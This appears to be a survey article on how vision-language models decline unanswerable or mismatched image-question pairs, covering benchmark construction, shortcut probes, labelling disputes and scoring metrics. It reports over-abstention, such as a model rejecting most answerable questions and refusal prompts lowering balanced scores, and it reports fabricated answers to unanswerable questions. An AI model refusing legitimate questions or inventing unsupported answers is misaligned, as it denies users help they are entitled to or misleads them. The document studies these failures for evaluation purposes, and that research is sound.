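# Abstention by vision-language models on unanswerable and mismatched image-question pairs

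## What makes an image-question pair unanswerable, and what a model should say

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text and replies in text. People use these models to read labels, describe surroundings to blind users, interpret charts and find information in photographs. Sometimes the image doesn't contain enough evidence to answer the question, for example because a label is too far from the camera or the object asked about isn't there. Such an image and question form an *unanswerable pair*. *Abstention* is declining to answer because the image lacks that evidence. A *fabrication* is a definite answer to such a pair, stated as if the image supported it.

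### From a picture to a sentence

In the usual design, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch looks like. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form a language model uses to represent words. The language model receives them together with the question, scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and picks one to add to the text. It repeats this until the reply is complete.

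This procedure doesn't stop when the image lacks the evidence needed to answer. The model encodes a blurred patch as a vector just as it does a patch of sharp print, and "I can't read the label" has to score higher than other replies, such as a plausible date. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, suspect that ordinary training favors the date because it mostly rewards substantive replies.

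The problem is older than VLMs. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about images, and early systems typically chose from a fixed set of answers, whatever the question. In *Question Relevance in VQA*, Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016) describe a system that answered "fire hydrant" when asked for the capital of Argentina. They say they were the first to study whether a question is relevant to its image. They distinguished two problems: deciding whether a question needs an image at all and, if it does, whether its assumptions hold for the given image. "What is the girl wearing?", for example, makes sense only for a picture with a girl in it. Their detectors reached 92% accuracy on the first problem and 74% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. The first is easier because a question's grammar reveals much about whether it concerns a picture, while checking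 an assumption requires some account of what the picture contains.

### One photograph, nine questions

Imagine a photograph of a wooden kitchen table, taken from about the height of the tabletop. Two opaque cups, one blue and one white, stand upright on it. A jar with a small printed label is behind them. The right end of the table is outside the frame.

| Case | Question | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
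| Object absent | What colour is the teapot? | There is no teapot in the picture, only two cups and a jar. |
| Detail too small | What is the expiry date on the jar? | The print is too small to read here. Could you send a close-up of the label? |
| Detail hidden | Is there coffee in the blue cup? | The side of the cup hides what is inside. A photo from above would show it. |
| Region outside the frame | What is at the right-hand end of the table? | The picture stops before that end. A wider shot would help. |
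| Fact that no image could show | Which cup did the owner buy first? | A photograph can't show that. The owner may remember. |
| False premise | Why is the white cup lying on its side? | It is standing upright, and so is the blue one. |
| Mismatched pair | Which runner is in the lead? | This is a picture of a kitchen table, with no race in it. Did you attach the wrong photo? |
| Absent-answer item | How many cups are on the table? (a) three (b) four (c) five | Two, which is not among the options. |
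| Incompatible-options item | How many cups are on the table? (a) wool (b) Tuesday (c) Norway | None of the options is a number. There are two cups. |

Davis's *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) lists thirteen kinds of unanswerable image question, including gibberish and recordings that contain no question. Most of the table's upper rows have a counterpart in that list. Davis treats a question about an absent object as a kind of false premise, which is logically right, since "What colour is the teapot?" assumes there is a teapot. The table lists absent objects separately from other false premises because they need a different correction. The reply to the teapot question only has to say that there is no teapot, while the reply about the white cup has to describe the cup's actual state. "Is there a teapot in the picture?" belongs in neither row, because the image shows that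 the answer is no.

The last three rows follow the definitions of Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, who brought the question to VLMs in a multiple-choice form. They distinguish three settings:

- *Absent answer detection*: the question fits the image, but the test makers have removed the correct option. Such a question is an absent-answer item.
- *Incompatible answer set detection*: the options have nothing to do with what the question asks. This is an incompatible-options item.
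- *Incompatible visual question detection*: the question does not fit the image at all. This is a mismatched pair, here with answer options attached.

In the first two settings, the image is sufficient to answer the question, but the options don't include the correct answer. Both settings are useful because removing the correct option can leave one that is nearly right. If the question is what colour the darker cup is, and the missing option is "navy", a model that picks "blue" has hardly made a mistake. Using unrelated options, such as ones about wool and Norway, avoids this problem.

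*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same work, puts more emphasis on what the settings show about a model's understanding. A high score on ordinary multiple-choice questions does not guarantee that the model understood the answers. If it picks the correct answer, "two", when that is listed, but picks "three" when it is not, it may only have been choosing the least implausible option both times.

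Whether a pair is unanswerable depends on the question as much as on the picture. *TUBench* (2024) illustrates this with a table of football players' goals and misses. Hiding a number in the table makes a question unanswerable only if the question requires that number. Similarly, an unreadable label in a photo of a kitchen doesn't prevent a model from counting the cups.

False assumptions do not always make a question unanswerable either. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 41,000 image-question pairs, separates out three kinds of question that look defective but still have an answer. "How many cups are on this marble table?" wrongly describes a wooden table, but the count is still two. "What colour are the cups, and who washed them?" has an answerable half, which the model should supply. The third kind describes the wrong scene ("In this hospital canteen,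 how many cups are on the table?"), but the requested fact is still visible. Zhu and colleagues call this third kind "image-question mismatch", although these items are *answerable*, unlike mismatched pairs in the sense used here. Anyone who combines test sets should check which meaning the label has. Declining such questions is *over-abstention*, the refusal of a question that the image does answer.

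Some questions can be answered from general knowledge even when the image is irrelevant. If asked "What is the capital of Alaska?" about a picnic photograph, Davis would reply "What are you talking about?" Ray and colleagues observe that people instead draw on other knowledge and answer correctly when they can. For a present-day assistant, answering is clearly better, since the user gets a correct answer and the photograph does no harm. *MMOOC* allows for this by defining a pair as unanswerable only if the image and general world knowledge together don't support an answer.

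### What the reply should contain

Every reply in the table identifies the obstacle, and most add something the user can act on. "I'm unable to answer that" would be honest in all nine cases, but it wouldn't tell the user what the problem is.

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark of what is and is not visible in photographs, asks models to return a reason code with each judgment. Tripathi argues that different obstacles call for different corrective actions, such as moving closer, changing the viewpoint, removing whatever blocks the view or adding light. A reason code is therefore more useful than the reply Davis proposes for everything from tiny details to invisible facts, "I don't think it's possible to tell". The table needs a separate row for facts that no photograph could record, because a user who asks which cup is older and hears that a sharper picture might help will take another photograph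 that cannot answer the question.

Requests for a better picture matter most to people who cannot check the picture. Davis describes VizWiz, a collection of photographs and spoken questions from blind and visually impaired users of an app. Many of the photographs are of very low quality because the users could not check them, and 28% of the questions are unanswerable. A blind user who holds up a jar and asks for its expiry date needs to hear that the label is out of focus or the jar is facing the wrong way, because a confident wrong date could do real harm.

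When a question rests on a false premise, the model should correct it. Davis suggests that, besides denying the premise, the model should clear up the confusion behind the question where possible, as in "Those aren't boots, they're black sandals." Ray and colleagues had proposed something similar, answering "There is no woman" when someone asks what the woman in a picture of a cat is wearing. According to Davis, Mahendru and colleagues had by 2017 trained a system to produce such denials, for instance that the ground in a picture is not wet.

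The best reply to an absent-answer item gives the answer and points out that it isn't among the options. Miyai and colleagues accept "none of the above", "I cannot answer", or an answer similar to the option they removed. A marking scheme that didn't accept the last of these would penalise the most helpful reply.

Ray and colleagues showed 28 crowd workers two systems' replies to 120 questions. The first system always answered, while the second replied that the question did not seem meaningful for the image when its detector judged the question irrelevant. The workers picked the second system as more intelligent, reasonable and human-like 65.8% of the time, and the first 1.6% of the time. They often preferred the second even when it wrongly declined a legitimate question, if the first had answered that question incorrectly. The setup somewhat favored abstention, because about four fifths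 of the questions were irrelevant and the underlying VQA model got only 54% of the relevant ones right. Users would probably be less patient with needless refusals if the model were stronger and most questions were sensible. The study also did not compare a stock reply with a specific one.

More recent work does look at the content of the reply. He and Chen criticize existing methods for generic refusals, as well as for fabrications and explanations that the image does not support. Zhu and colleagues score declining separately from the reason given. A model that declines the question about the expiry date because "the jar has no label" therefore loses credit for the explanation.

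Some replies decline to answer but still offer a guess. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) call this partial abstention in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, and give the pattern "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…". The guess can be useful if it rests on something visible in the image, but saying "I can't answer" first doesn't make an invented detail, such as an expiry date, any better.

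### Three reasons to decline

The survey by Wen and colleagues uses "abstention" more broadly than this, to cover every refusal to answer, and groups the grounds for refusal under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. Its formal version uses three values, each from 0 to 1: *a*(x) is the degree to which a query x can be answered, *c*(x, y) is the model's confidence in a response y, and *h* is the degree to which query and response accord with human values. The system declines outright if any value is 0, answers in full if all are 1, and otherwise combines them using a rule chosen by the designer.

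This calculation produces a single value, so a user who reads only "I can't help with that" can't tell which of the three inputs was low, though each calls for a different reply. If the user asks for the expiry date on the jar, the model should ask for another photograph. If the user asks which pottery made the blue cup, the photograph may show the glaze and shape clearly enough for a collector to identify the maker. A model with low confidence should then say that it doesn't recognise the maker but that someone else might. If the user asks how to slip something into the white cup without its owner noticing, the quality of the photograph doesn't matter. Declining to answer is then a safety refusal, which "abstention" here excludes.

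Some experimental evidence supports treating safety refusals separately from abstention for lack of evidence. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tests three models on MoHoBench, a benchmark of visual questions that cannot be answered from their images. Instructions to decline for lack of evidence, or to decline in general, affected the models' refusals more strongly than a safety instruction that the experimenters had deliberately mismatched to the task. This result shows an effect of wording and does not prove that models handle the two kinds of refusal through separate internal mechanisms. Still, it is enough reason not to assume that a model that is cautious about dangerous requests will also abstain when asked about a blurry label.

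Missing evidence is harder to separate from a model's lack of ability. In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose two boundaries. The *extrinsic* boundary separates what the image contains from what it lacks, and it is the same for every model. The *intrinsic* boundary encloses what a particular model can perceive in the image or already knows, so it varies by model. They want a model to decline questions that fall outside either boundary. A question about what is in the opaque cup falls outside the extrinsic boundary, and a question about who made the cup may fall outside the intrinsic one.

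If every head is visible in a photograph of a packed stadium stand, a patient person could zoom in and count the people. Many VLMs shrink large pictures before encoding them, so the language model may receive almost no information about each head. The encoder's output is then insufficient to answer how many people are in the stand, even though the file contains enough evidence. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, this is an intrinsic limit because the information is in the image. It is hard for the model to distinguish from an extrinsic limit, because a head blurred by shrinking looks much the same as one that was already blurred in the original photograph.

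Several classifications have the same problem. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) has a category for questions too complex to answer exactly, which is where the stadium example would probably go. It places this category under *epistemic* uncertainty, which more information could reduce, rather than *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from inherent unpredictability. But its definition of epistemic uncertainty covers both insufficient data and a model's limited understanding, the same two reasons that are confused in the stadium example. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) argues that the epistemic-aleatoric division is too coarse for VLMs, whose uncertainty may come from the image, the text or the interaction between them. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flawed questions, has a "Beyond Ability" error type that includes both objects outside the frame and actions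 that a model cannot perform, such as clicking a button in the image.

Davis suggests saying "I don't think it's possible to tell" when nobody could answer the question from the picture, and "I can't judge" when somebody else perhaps could. He admits that these categories are not clear-cut, since a sharper viewer might work out from the way a woman is sitting whether she is barefoot, even though her feet are out of sight. For the stadium, "I can't judge" fits, and a good reply would also give a rough figure, marked as an estimate, and ask for a closer view of one section.

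A test needs a firmer rule, because somebody has to label each item as answerable or not before any model sees it. Tripathi bases the label on what a careful human could tell from the photo with reasonable confidence. This keeps the label fixed as models improve, and it settles most kitchen-table cases. For the stadium, the rule doesn't specify how long the human may look or whether they may zoom in. A test maker who includes such pictures has to decide both in advance, or a model that counts correctly may lose marks for not abstaining.

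## Building test pairs and checking them for shortcuts

To get unanswerable items, test makers can collect questions that people really asked about bad photographs, alter answerable items so that they no longer have an answer, or have a model write new questions about ordinary pictures. Each method leaves patterns in the items. A pattern is a *shortcut* if it reveals, from the question alone or the image alone, whether an item is answerable. For example, if every table with an unanswerable question has a blank cell, a model can learn to decline whenever it sees a blank, without reading the question.

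### Collecting real failures

VizWiz's photographs and questions come from blind users, so its unanswerable pairs occur naturally. Ten annotators look at each pair. He and Chen took examples from the training set and counted a question as unanswerable only if at least seven of the ten annotators had voted that it was. They kept 1,310 questions with nine or ten votes and drew 393 more from those with seven or eight.

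The best reason to test on these defects is that an assistant will meet them in daily use. But a blurred photograph of a jar comes without a sharp copy, so a tester can't ask the same question about both and see whether the reply changes. The blur may also be a shortcut. A detector trained on such pictures could learn to decline every question about a blurred photograph, even an answerable one such as what colour the jar is. He and Chen did not run their shortcut test on VizWiz, so their results don't measure this risk.

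### Spoiling questions that have answers

Adapting an existing test takes less work and pairs every altered question with its original. Miyai and colleagues built the first version of their benchmark, MM-UPD, from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of abilities that range from locating objects to social reasoning. For absent-answer items, they deleted the correct option from each question. They excluded questions with only two options, which would have been left with one, and removed ambiguous cases by hand. This produced 820 items. For incompatible-options items, they shuffled the sets of options among the questions and removed cases in which a set happened to suit its new question, which left 919.

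Mismatched pairs needed more care, because a question like "Is there a teapot in the picture?" can be answered for any photograph. Miyai and colleagues excluded such questions, shuffled the images among the remaining ones and checked the results by hand. This left only 356 items, which brought the total to 2,095.

Questions paired with random images tend to be easy to recognise as unanswerable. *TUBench* took 50 unanswerable questions, each written for a particular photograph, and compared three versions of each pair. One kept the original photograph, one used a similar scene that lacked something the question mentioned, and one used a random photograph. GPT-4o recognised 60% of the original pairs as unanswerable, 88% of those with a similar scene and 98% of those with a random photograph. Noticing that a question about a television is paired with a picture of a street is a much coarser judgment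 than deciding whether a label is legible.

Editing gives finer control. UNK-VQA, published by Guo and colleagues in 2024, alters images and questions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. According to He and Chen, it has 11,036 questions, 5,991 of them unanswerable. Three of its five subsets alter the image: a misleading context, a masked object, or an object copied or moved. The other two alter the question so that it specifies too much or leaves out details. Including answerable questions, the subsets range from 807 questions for masked objects to 4,936 for over-specified questions.

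The 2,354 questions in *TUBench*, of which 1,151 are unanswerable, fall into four parts:

- *Code* (480 questions). Annotators take a screenshot of a short program and add a random function, leave out the line that sets a variable, or cut lines off.
- *Photographs* (500). Annotators write yes/no questions about crowded COCO scenes, with at least 20 objects of at least four types. Half of the questions concern something hidden, indistinct, outside the frame, spatially indeterminate or simply not indicated.
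- *Geometry* (974). They delete a condition from a geometry problem, after checking that the diagram doesn't supply it.
- *Tables* (400). They cover a cell that the question depends on.

The code questions show how to write good answerable companions. In one screenshot, a program prints "Hello" or "World" depending on a random number, so nobody can say whether the output is "Hello". Annotators also asked whether the output is "hello" in lower case, which it can't be, and how likely a particular output is, which is easy to work out. A model that declines whenever it sees a random function will get these answerable questions wrong.

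### Generating questions and filtering them

Models can write far more questions than annotators can, but most of the work is then in discarding unsuitable ones. VAD-R, a benchmark that He and Chen published in September 2026, uses unedited photographs from DOCCI, a collection with detailed descriptions. A large model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, wrote answerable and unanswerable questions about the photographs, each with its reasoning and, if unanswerable, the cause. A first quality check left 30,386 questions. He and Chen then removed those whose wording alone revealed whether they were answerable, keeping roughly the hardest third, or 8,357. Of these, 4,066 were meant to be unanswerable. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared each of them with its photograph and passed only 926, fewer than one in four. He and Chen added an equal number of answerable questions and split the resulting 1,852 into 1,226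 for training, 326 for development and 300 for testing.

This procedure produces many counting questions, which make up 44% of VAD-R. More than half of the unanswerable questions concern something too small or too low in resolution, and 44% concern something blocked or otherwise not visible (a question can be unanswerable for more than one reason). Less than 10% concern wholly absent objects. A model could do well on MM-UPD's mismatched pairs, which require it to notice that a whole scene is wrong, and still fail on VAD-R.

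MoHoBench uses a different filter. Zhu, Duan and colleagues, in *MoHoBench* (not the group that made MMOOC), had four models write questions about photographs and some AI-generated images. They put every question to five strong models and kept it only if at least three tried to answer. OpenAI's o1 then checked that each question belonged to its intended type. From more than 80,000 survivors, they selected 12,158 questions on 2,334 images, so that every image had all four types:

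- *Context dependent* (3,122 questions): the answer requires background that the image lacks, such as why some elephants have gathered near water.
- *False premises* (2,623): the question assumes something that the image contradicts.
- *Subjective or philosophical* (3,983): the question asks, for instance, whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings.
- *Vague description* (2,430): the question refers to something like "the thing behind them".

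The largest question type in MoHoBench doesn't fit well in a test of abstention, because someone who asks what a photograph evokes wants an opinion, and a better photograph wouldn't settle the question. The vague questions call for a request to clarify, which is closer to abstention but still different. A tester who cares about missing visual evidence should report the other two types separately. MoHoBench also has no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect refusal rate.

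MMOOC, from July 2026, fills this gap. Its more than 41,000 pairs include the three kinds of distracting but answerable question described earlier. Its five unanswerable types are ambiguity, false premises, uncertain spatial or physical relations, unclear symbols or logic, and missing background. Each type appears in yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended form. Zhu and colleagues combined questions from three models with questions that people designed, and added mismatched pairs by shuffling three older benchmarks. For yes/no questions with a misleading premise, they instructed the model to write one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, so that a model being tested can't score well by always agreeing.

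To filter MMOOC, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately whether each generated question could be answered, and kept it only if all three agreed. People then reviewed every remaining item, corrected small errors, and called in another annotator to settle disagreements. The benchmark's total size is a poor guide to the precision of the published scores. Most of the refusal rates for the generated questions are even-numbered whole percentages, as they would be with about 50 questions per category.

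MoHoBench keeps questions that strong models wrongly tried to answer, which makes the test harder, especially for the five models whose mistakes were used to select the questions. Zhu and colleagues then scored several of those models on the benchmark. MMOOC keeps questions on which strong models agree, which gives cleaner labels but probably discards borderline cases, such as print that one viewer can just read and another can't. After either filter, a model's failure rate does not estimate how often it would fabricate answers in ordinary use.

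### Testing for shortcuts

He and Chen test for shortcuts by hiding half of each item. They first give Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights unchanged, the question and any answer options without the image. They record the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed at the last position of the input, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers whether the full item is answerable. They then repeat the procedure with the image and no question.

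The probe has to predict labels for items it hasn't seen. He and Chen divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, rotating which part is held out. They keep related items in the same part, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a near copy, and average the results over three runs. The probe's accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the more common label, which is 50% on a balanced set and higher on an unbalanced one.

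| Test items | Question only | Image only | Always naming the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, absent-answer | 99.84% | 57.40% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD, incompatible-options | 98.10% | 50.00% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, mismatched | 50.01% | 74.71% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, code | 57.29% | 61.88% | 55.4% |
| TUBench, photographs | 77.93% | 50.13% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, geometry | 77.24% | 50.00% | 50.0% |
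| TUBench, tables | 50.00% | 99.67% | 50.0% |
| UNK-VQA, all | 54.04% | 52.59% | 54.3% (53.4% for the images) |
| VAD-R, test portion | 48.22% | 47.56% | 50.0% |

The 99.84% for absent-answer items probably has little to do with what the questions mean. He and Chen attribute it to the removal of options and to standard wording, and their item counts support the first explanation. They list 3,178 answerable and 2,359 unanswerable items, far more than the original 820 questions. Miyai and colleagues repeat each question with its options in rotated order. If there is one copy per option, deleting an option also removes one copy of each question, which fits the difference of 819 between the two counts almost exactly. If every question started with three or four options, the counts imply that about 720 had four.
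Classifying items with four options as answerable and those with fewer as unanswerable would then be right about 95% of the time. Some other trace of the deletion, such as a gap in the lettering, could account for the rest.

A high text-only score is less of a defect for incompatible-options items, because the task is to notice that the options don't fit the question. If a question asks for the number of cups and the options are wool, Tuesday and Norway, anyone can see the problem without the picture. However, the text-only score of 98.10% does mean that this part of MM-UPD hardly tests vision.

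For TUBench's photographs, the probe may identify unanswerable questions by their subject matter. These questions ask whether the books in a cabinet are novels, or whether a ceremony marks the opening of a school, which photographs seldom show. In the geometry problems, the unanswerable version states one condition fewer, so the length of the text alone would help the probe.

A text-only probe found no sign that the wording of UNK-VQA's questions reveals whether they can be answered. He and Chen's summary lists 61.46% as the dataset's highest text-only result for any subset, which could suggest a slight shortcut. However, exactly 61.46% of the questions in that subset are unanswerable, so the probe did no better than always answering "unanswerable".

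When the answerable and unanswerable versions of a test item share an image or a question, only the part that differs can reveal the label. TUBench's table items use the same question in both versions, but only the unanswerable version has a covered cell, which can give a model a shortcut. Its geometry problems use the same diagram in both versions, and the wording of the question reveals the label.

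A crossed design prevents shortcuts through either the question or the image. For example, two photographs of the kitchen table from the first section can each be paired with the same two questions, one about the expiry date and one about the contents of the cup. One photograph shows the jar's label clearly but hides what is in the cup. The other, taken from above, shows the coffee but not the label. Each photograph answers only one question, and each question is answerable from only one photograph, so a model given just the question or just the image has even odds of guessing whether the pair is answerable.

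VAD-R's figures of about 48% are encouraging, but the test was easier to pass than it appears from the table. He and Chen removed text shortcuts using the features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and then looked for shortcuts with the same features, so a different model might still find some. Their probe also used only 300 questions, compared with thousands for the other benchmarks. At that size, blind guessing would usually score from 44% to 56%, so a small shortcut could go unnoticed.

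Because the filter removes questions whose wording suggests the correct label, VAD-R has a larger share of unanswerable questions that sound answerable and answerable questions that sound unanswerable. This helps test whether a model uses the image, but it also makes VAD-R harder than a random sample of user questions.

### Whether a shortcut helps an untrained model

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples that a missing option means "unanswerable". A cue that gives a probe 99% accuracy might not help a model at all if the model is tested without such training.

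*TUBench* tests whether a covered table cell by itself prompts models to decline. It uses 168 answerable tables and two altered versions of each. One version covers a cell needed to answer the question, and the other covers an irrelevant cell. If covering a cell were enough to make models decline, they would do worse on the tables with an irrelevant cell covered, which are still answerable, than on the originals. The commercial models did about equally well on both. They did much worse on the unanswerable tables, even though the covered cell was plainly visible.

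Results on absent-answer items support the same conclusion. Miyai and colleagues found that, without a hint that the options might all be wrong, LLaVA-1.5 got both versions of a question right in only 0.6% of cases. The model could have used the number of options as a shortcut, but it evidently didn't.

So the objection is largely right about these two shortcuts, and a high probe score is no reason to discard results from models tested without fine-tuning. But the leak is serious for anything fitted to the data. A model fine-tuned on TUBench's tables could learn to look for covered cells, and would then decline to answer questions about the answerable tables in the 168-table experiment. A detector that reads a model's internal activations could learn the same rule, as the probe did. Even a confidence threshold can be tuned to the leak if it is chosen on a development set that has it. Adding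 tables with irrelevant cells covered would help in all three cases, because a covered cell would no longer mean that the question is unanswerable.

Some cues could help a model without further training because they match language patterns it has already learned. For example, a question about what a man was thinking sounds unanswerable with or without his photograph. Zhu and colleagues checked for such cues in MMOOC by giving 18 models questions without the images. Refusal rates ranged from 4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 92% for Gemma-4-26B. They attribute the refusals to recognisable verbal cues in some questions or to general caution in some models.

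When a model is tested without the image, a high refusal rate is hard to interpret, because declining is the correct response to almost any question about a missing picture. Comparing the refusal rates for questions labelled unanswerable and questions labelled answerable is more informative. If the model declines 80% of each kind, the wording has not helped it tell them apart. If it declines 80% of the unanswerable questions and 30% of the answerable ones, it can partly tell them apart by wording, and this may contribute to its score with the image. This check needs no probe, and the result applies directly to the model under test.

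### Who decides that a detail is too small

Labels can still be wrong after shortcuts are removed. Deleting the right option from a multiple-choice question makes the "unanswerable" label fairly secure, but somebody has to judge whether a distant sign is legible. *TUBench* bases this judgment on what an average person could tell by looking at the image. Three reviewers with doctorates, all from outside the research, checked the code and photograph questions, and a question was excluded if more than half of them found it unsuitable.

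Even so, some labels are open to dispute. One TUBench question asks whether the television in a furnished living room is larger than 15 inches. The official label is "unanswerable" because the picture has no clear reference for size, but many people would compare the screen with the sofa and say yes. Another question asks whether a building with three visible floors has fewer than five. The "unanswerable" label is easier to defend there because the edge of the image cuts the building off.

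A similar difficulty appears in the example that Zhu and colleagues use to introduce MoHoBench, which asks whether a shop's visitors are mostly locals or tourists. A model answers "locals" after noting that there is no English signage and that locals seem more likely. Zhu and colleagues class this response as dishonest. The final answer is firmer than the evidence allows, but the model bases its inference on something visible and explains it. A scorer can't determine from the label "unanswerable" alone whether a cautious inference is acceptable.

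In the VizWiz examples that He and Chen selected, two or three of the ten annotators dissented on 393 of 1,703 questions (23%). Disagreement is probably more common in the full collection, because He and Chen excluded questions on which fewer than seven annotators agreed and took every eligible question with nine or ten votes before adding any others.

Several benchmarks report agreement figures above 90%, but not all of these figures measure agreement about whether a question is answerable. In MoHoBench, annotators agreed with each other 95.24% of the time, but they were judging the models' responses, and it is usually much easier to tell whether a reply is a refusal than whether the question deserved one.

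For VAD-R, He and Chen asked one expert to check 100 test questions, spread across visual skills and both labels. The expert confirmed 93, rejected 6 and found 1 borderline. With a sample of 100, the true share of correct labels plausibly lies between about 86% and 97%. An error rate of 6% would mean about 18 wrong labels among the 300 test questions, so a gap of a few points between two models may come from labeling errors. Because only one expert checked the questions, we can't know how often a second would have agreed.

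The expert was given an answer or explanation to check, and accepting one is easier than producing it from scratch. Qwen3.6-27B also saw the proposed explanation, along with the image, when it audited the unanswerable questions. It may also have received a reduced version of the image, so "too small" could be more accurate for that version than for the original file.

The choice of auditor also affects the scores. When He and Chen directly asked Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models they tested, it recognised 96.7% of the unanswerable questions. Some of that success comes from how the questions were selected, since the same model had already rated every one of them unanswerable.

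### A checklist for a new test set

1. Write down who the imagined viewer is, whether they may zoom in, how long they may look, and what general knowledge they may use. Say whether a marked estimate or a cautious inference counts as an answer.
2. Choose the source to suit the purpose. Use real user photographs to predict failures in a product, and controlled edits to find out which kind of missing evidence a model overlooks.
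3. Give every unanswerable item an answerable twin. Where possible, cross two questions with two images, so that each appears equally often with both labels.
4. Make the twins look alike. If an absent-answer item has three options, delete a wrong option from its answerable twin and letter both sets afresh. If some images have covered regions, cover irrelevant regions in others.
5. Add answerable questions with false premises, unanswerable halves or wrong scene descriptions, to catch over-abstention.
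6. If models write or filter the questions, keep those models out of the final comparison, or mark their scores. Record how many questions each filter removed.
7. Have at least three people label each item without seeing the intended label or explanation. Keep the votes, and put items that divide people into a separate group instead of forcing a label on them.
8. Train question-only and image-only probes on each part of the set, using a model that played no role in the filtering. Keep copies of an item on the same side of every split, and compare the result with always naming the commoner label.
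9. Run the models under test without the image on both kinds of question, and compare their refusal rates.
10. Repair or drop any part that leaks, then repeat steps 8 and 9. If a leaking part has to stay, use it only for models tested cold, and never to train a model or set a threshold.

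## Scoring answers and abstentions together

If a tester scores only one kind of item, a model can look perfect by answering every question, which avoids over-abstaining, or by always replying "I can't tell", which avoids fabricating. For this reason, *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rejects ranking models by either accuracy or abstention rate alone.

Real models can come close to these extremes. In a test that He and Chen call *explicit judgment*, the model has to say whether the image suffices to answer the question. Of the eleven models they tested, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recognised the largest share of the unanswerable questions (98.7%), but it also rejected 61.6% of the answerable ones.

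### One hundred matched pairs

Suppose a test has 100 matched pairs, each with a solvable and an unsolvable version of the same item. Of the solvable versions, a model answers 80 correctly (C), answers 10 wrongly (W) and refuses 10 (R). Of the unsolvable versions, it declines 60 (D) and makes up answers to 40 (M). The total number of items, N, is 200.

The table compares this model with one that always answers and gets every solvable version right, and with one that always declines. In the harmonic mean formula, a is accuracy on solvable items, C / (C + W + R), and b is accuracy on unsolvable items, which is the same as abstention recall.

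| Measure | Formula | Example model | Always answers | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | (C + W) / (C + W + R) | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Abstention recall | D / (D + M) | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| F1 on the unanswerable class | 2D / (2D + R + M) | 70.6% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Harmonic mean | 2ab / (a + b) | 68.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Dual accuracy | pairs with both versions right / all pairs | 40% to 60% | 0% | 0% |
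| Coverage | (C + W + M) / N | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Risk | (W + M) / (C + W + M) | 38.5% | 50% | undefined |
| Effective reliability, c = 1 | (C − c(W + M)) / N | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective reliability, c = 3 | same | −0.35 | −1 | 0 |

*Answer recall* is the share of answerable items on which the model gives any answer, right or wrong. It measures only over-abstention, so a model that answers 90 of 100 answerable items scores 90% even if all 90 answers are wrong.

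*F1* combines abstention recall with abstention precision, the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted. Here precision is 60 out of 70, or 85.7%. The last column shows the weakness of F1, since a model that declines every question scores 66.7%, only four points below the example model.

F1 can distort comparisons between models. For TUBench's geometry problems, half of which are unanswerable, He and Chen report an F1 of 64.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 19.5% for GPT-4o. The models' accuracies at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable problems were 51.8% and 55.1%, both near the 50% expected from guessing, yet LLaVA's F1 was more than three times GPT-4o's. These figures imply that LLaVA called about 86% of the unanswerable problems unanswerable, but also about 83% of the answerable ones. GPT-4o did so for about 11% of the unanswerable problems and 1% of the answerable ones. F1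 also varies with the share of unanswerable items. A model that always abstains would score 66.7% when half the items are unanswerable, but 44% when 28% are, as in VizWiz, so F1 scores from differently balanced test sets are not comparable.

The *harmonic mean* of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions is close to zero whenever either accuracy is. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason. When instructed to refuse if evidence was lacking, the paper's LLaVA-1.6 baseline got 93.8% of UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions right but only 6.1% of the answerable ones. Without the instruction, it got 33.2% of the unanswerable questions and 37.5% of the answerable ones right. The instruction raises the ordinary average from 35% to 50% but lowers the harmonic mean from 35.2% to 11.5%.

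*Dual accuracy* counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and declines the unsolvable one. If a model answers 80 of 100 solvable versions correctly and declines 60 of the unsolvable versions, its dual accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. It is 60% if the model correctly answered the solvable version of all 60 pairs it declined, and 40% if those 60 include all 20 pairs whose solvable version it got wrong. In the 40% case, some abstentions may reflect difficulty rather than missing evidence, because the model declined the unsolvable version of every question it couldn't answer. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is 68.6% in both cases.

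Readers can also use the lower limit to check published tables. Hasanov and colleagues report that unmodified LLaVA-1.6 got 78.8% of standard questions and 65.3% of incompatible-options items right. If both figures describe the same pairs, dual accuracy must be at least 44.1%, but the table gives 37.2%. A stricter pass rule for the dual score could explain the difference. Dual accuracies from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same pass rule.

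### Scores without a cutoff

All these measures need a decision to answer or decline. Some detectors instead give each item a score for how likely it is to be unanswerable. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable item has a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_U > s_A) + ½ P(s_U = s_A)

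Here s_U and s_A are the scores of the unanswerable and the answerable item. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. If the example model's only available score is whether it declined, its AUROC is 75%, the average of its abstention recall and answer recall.

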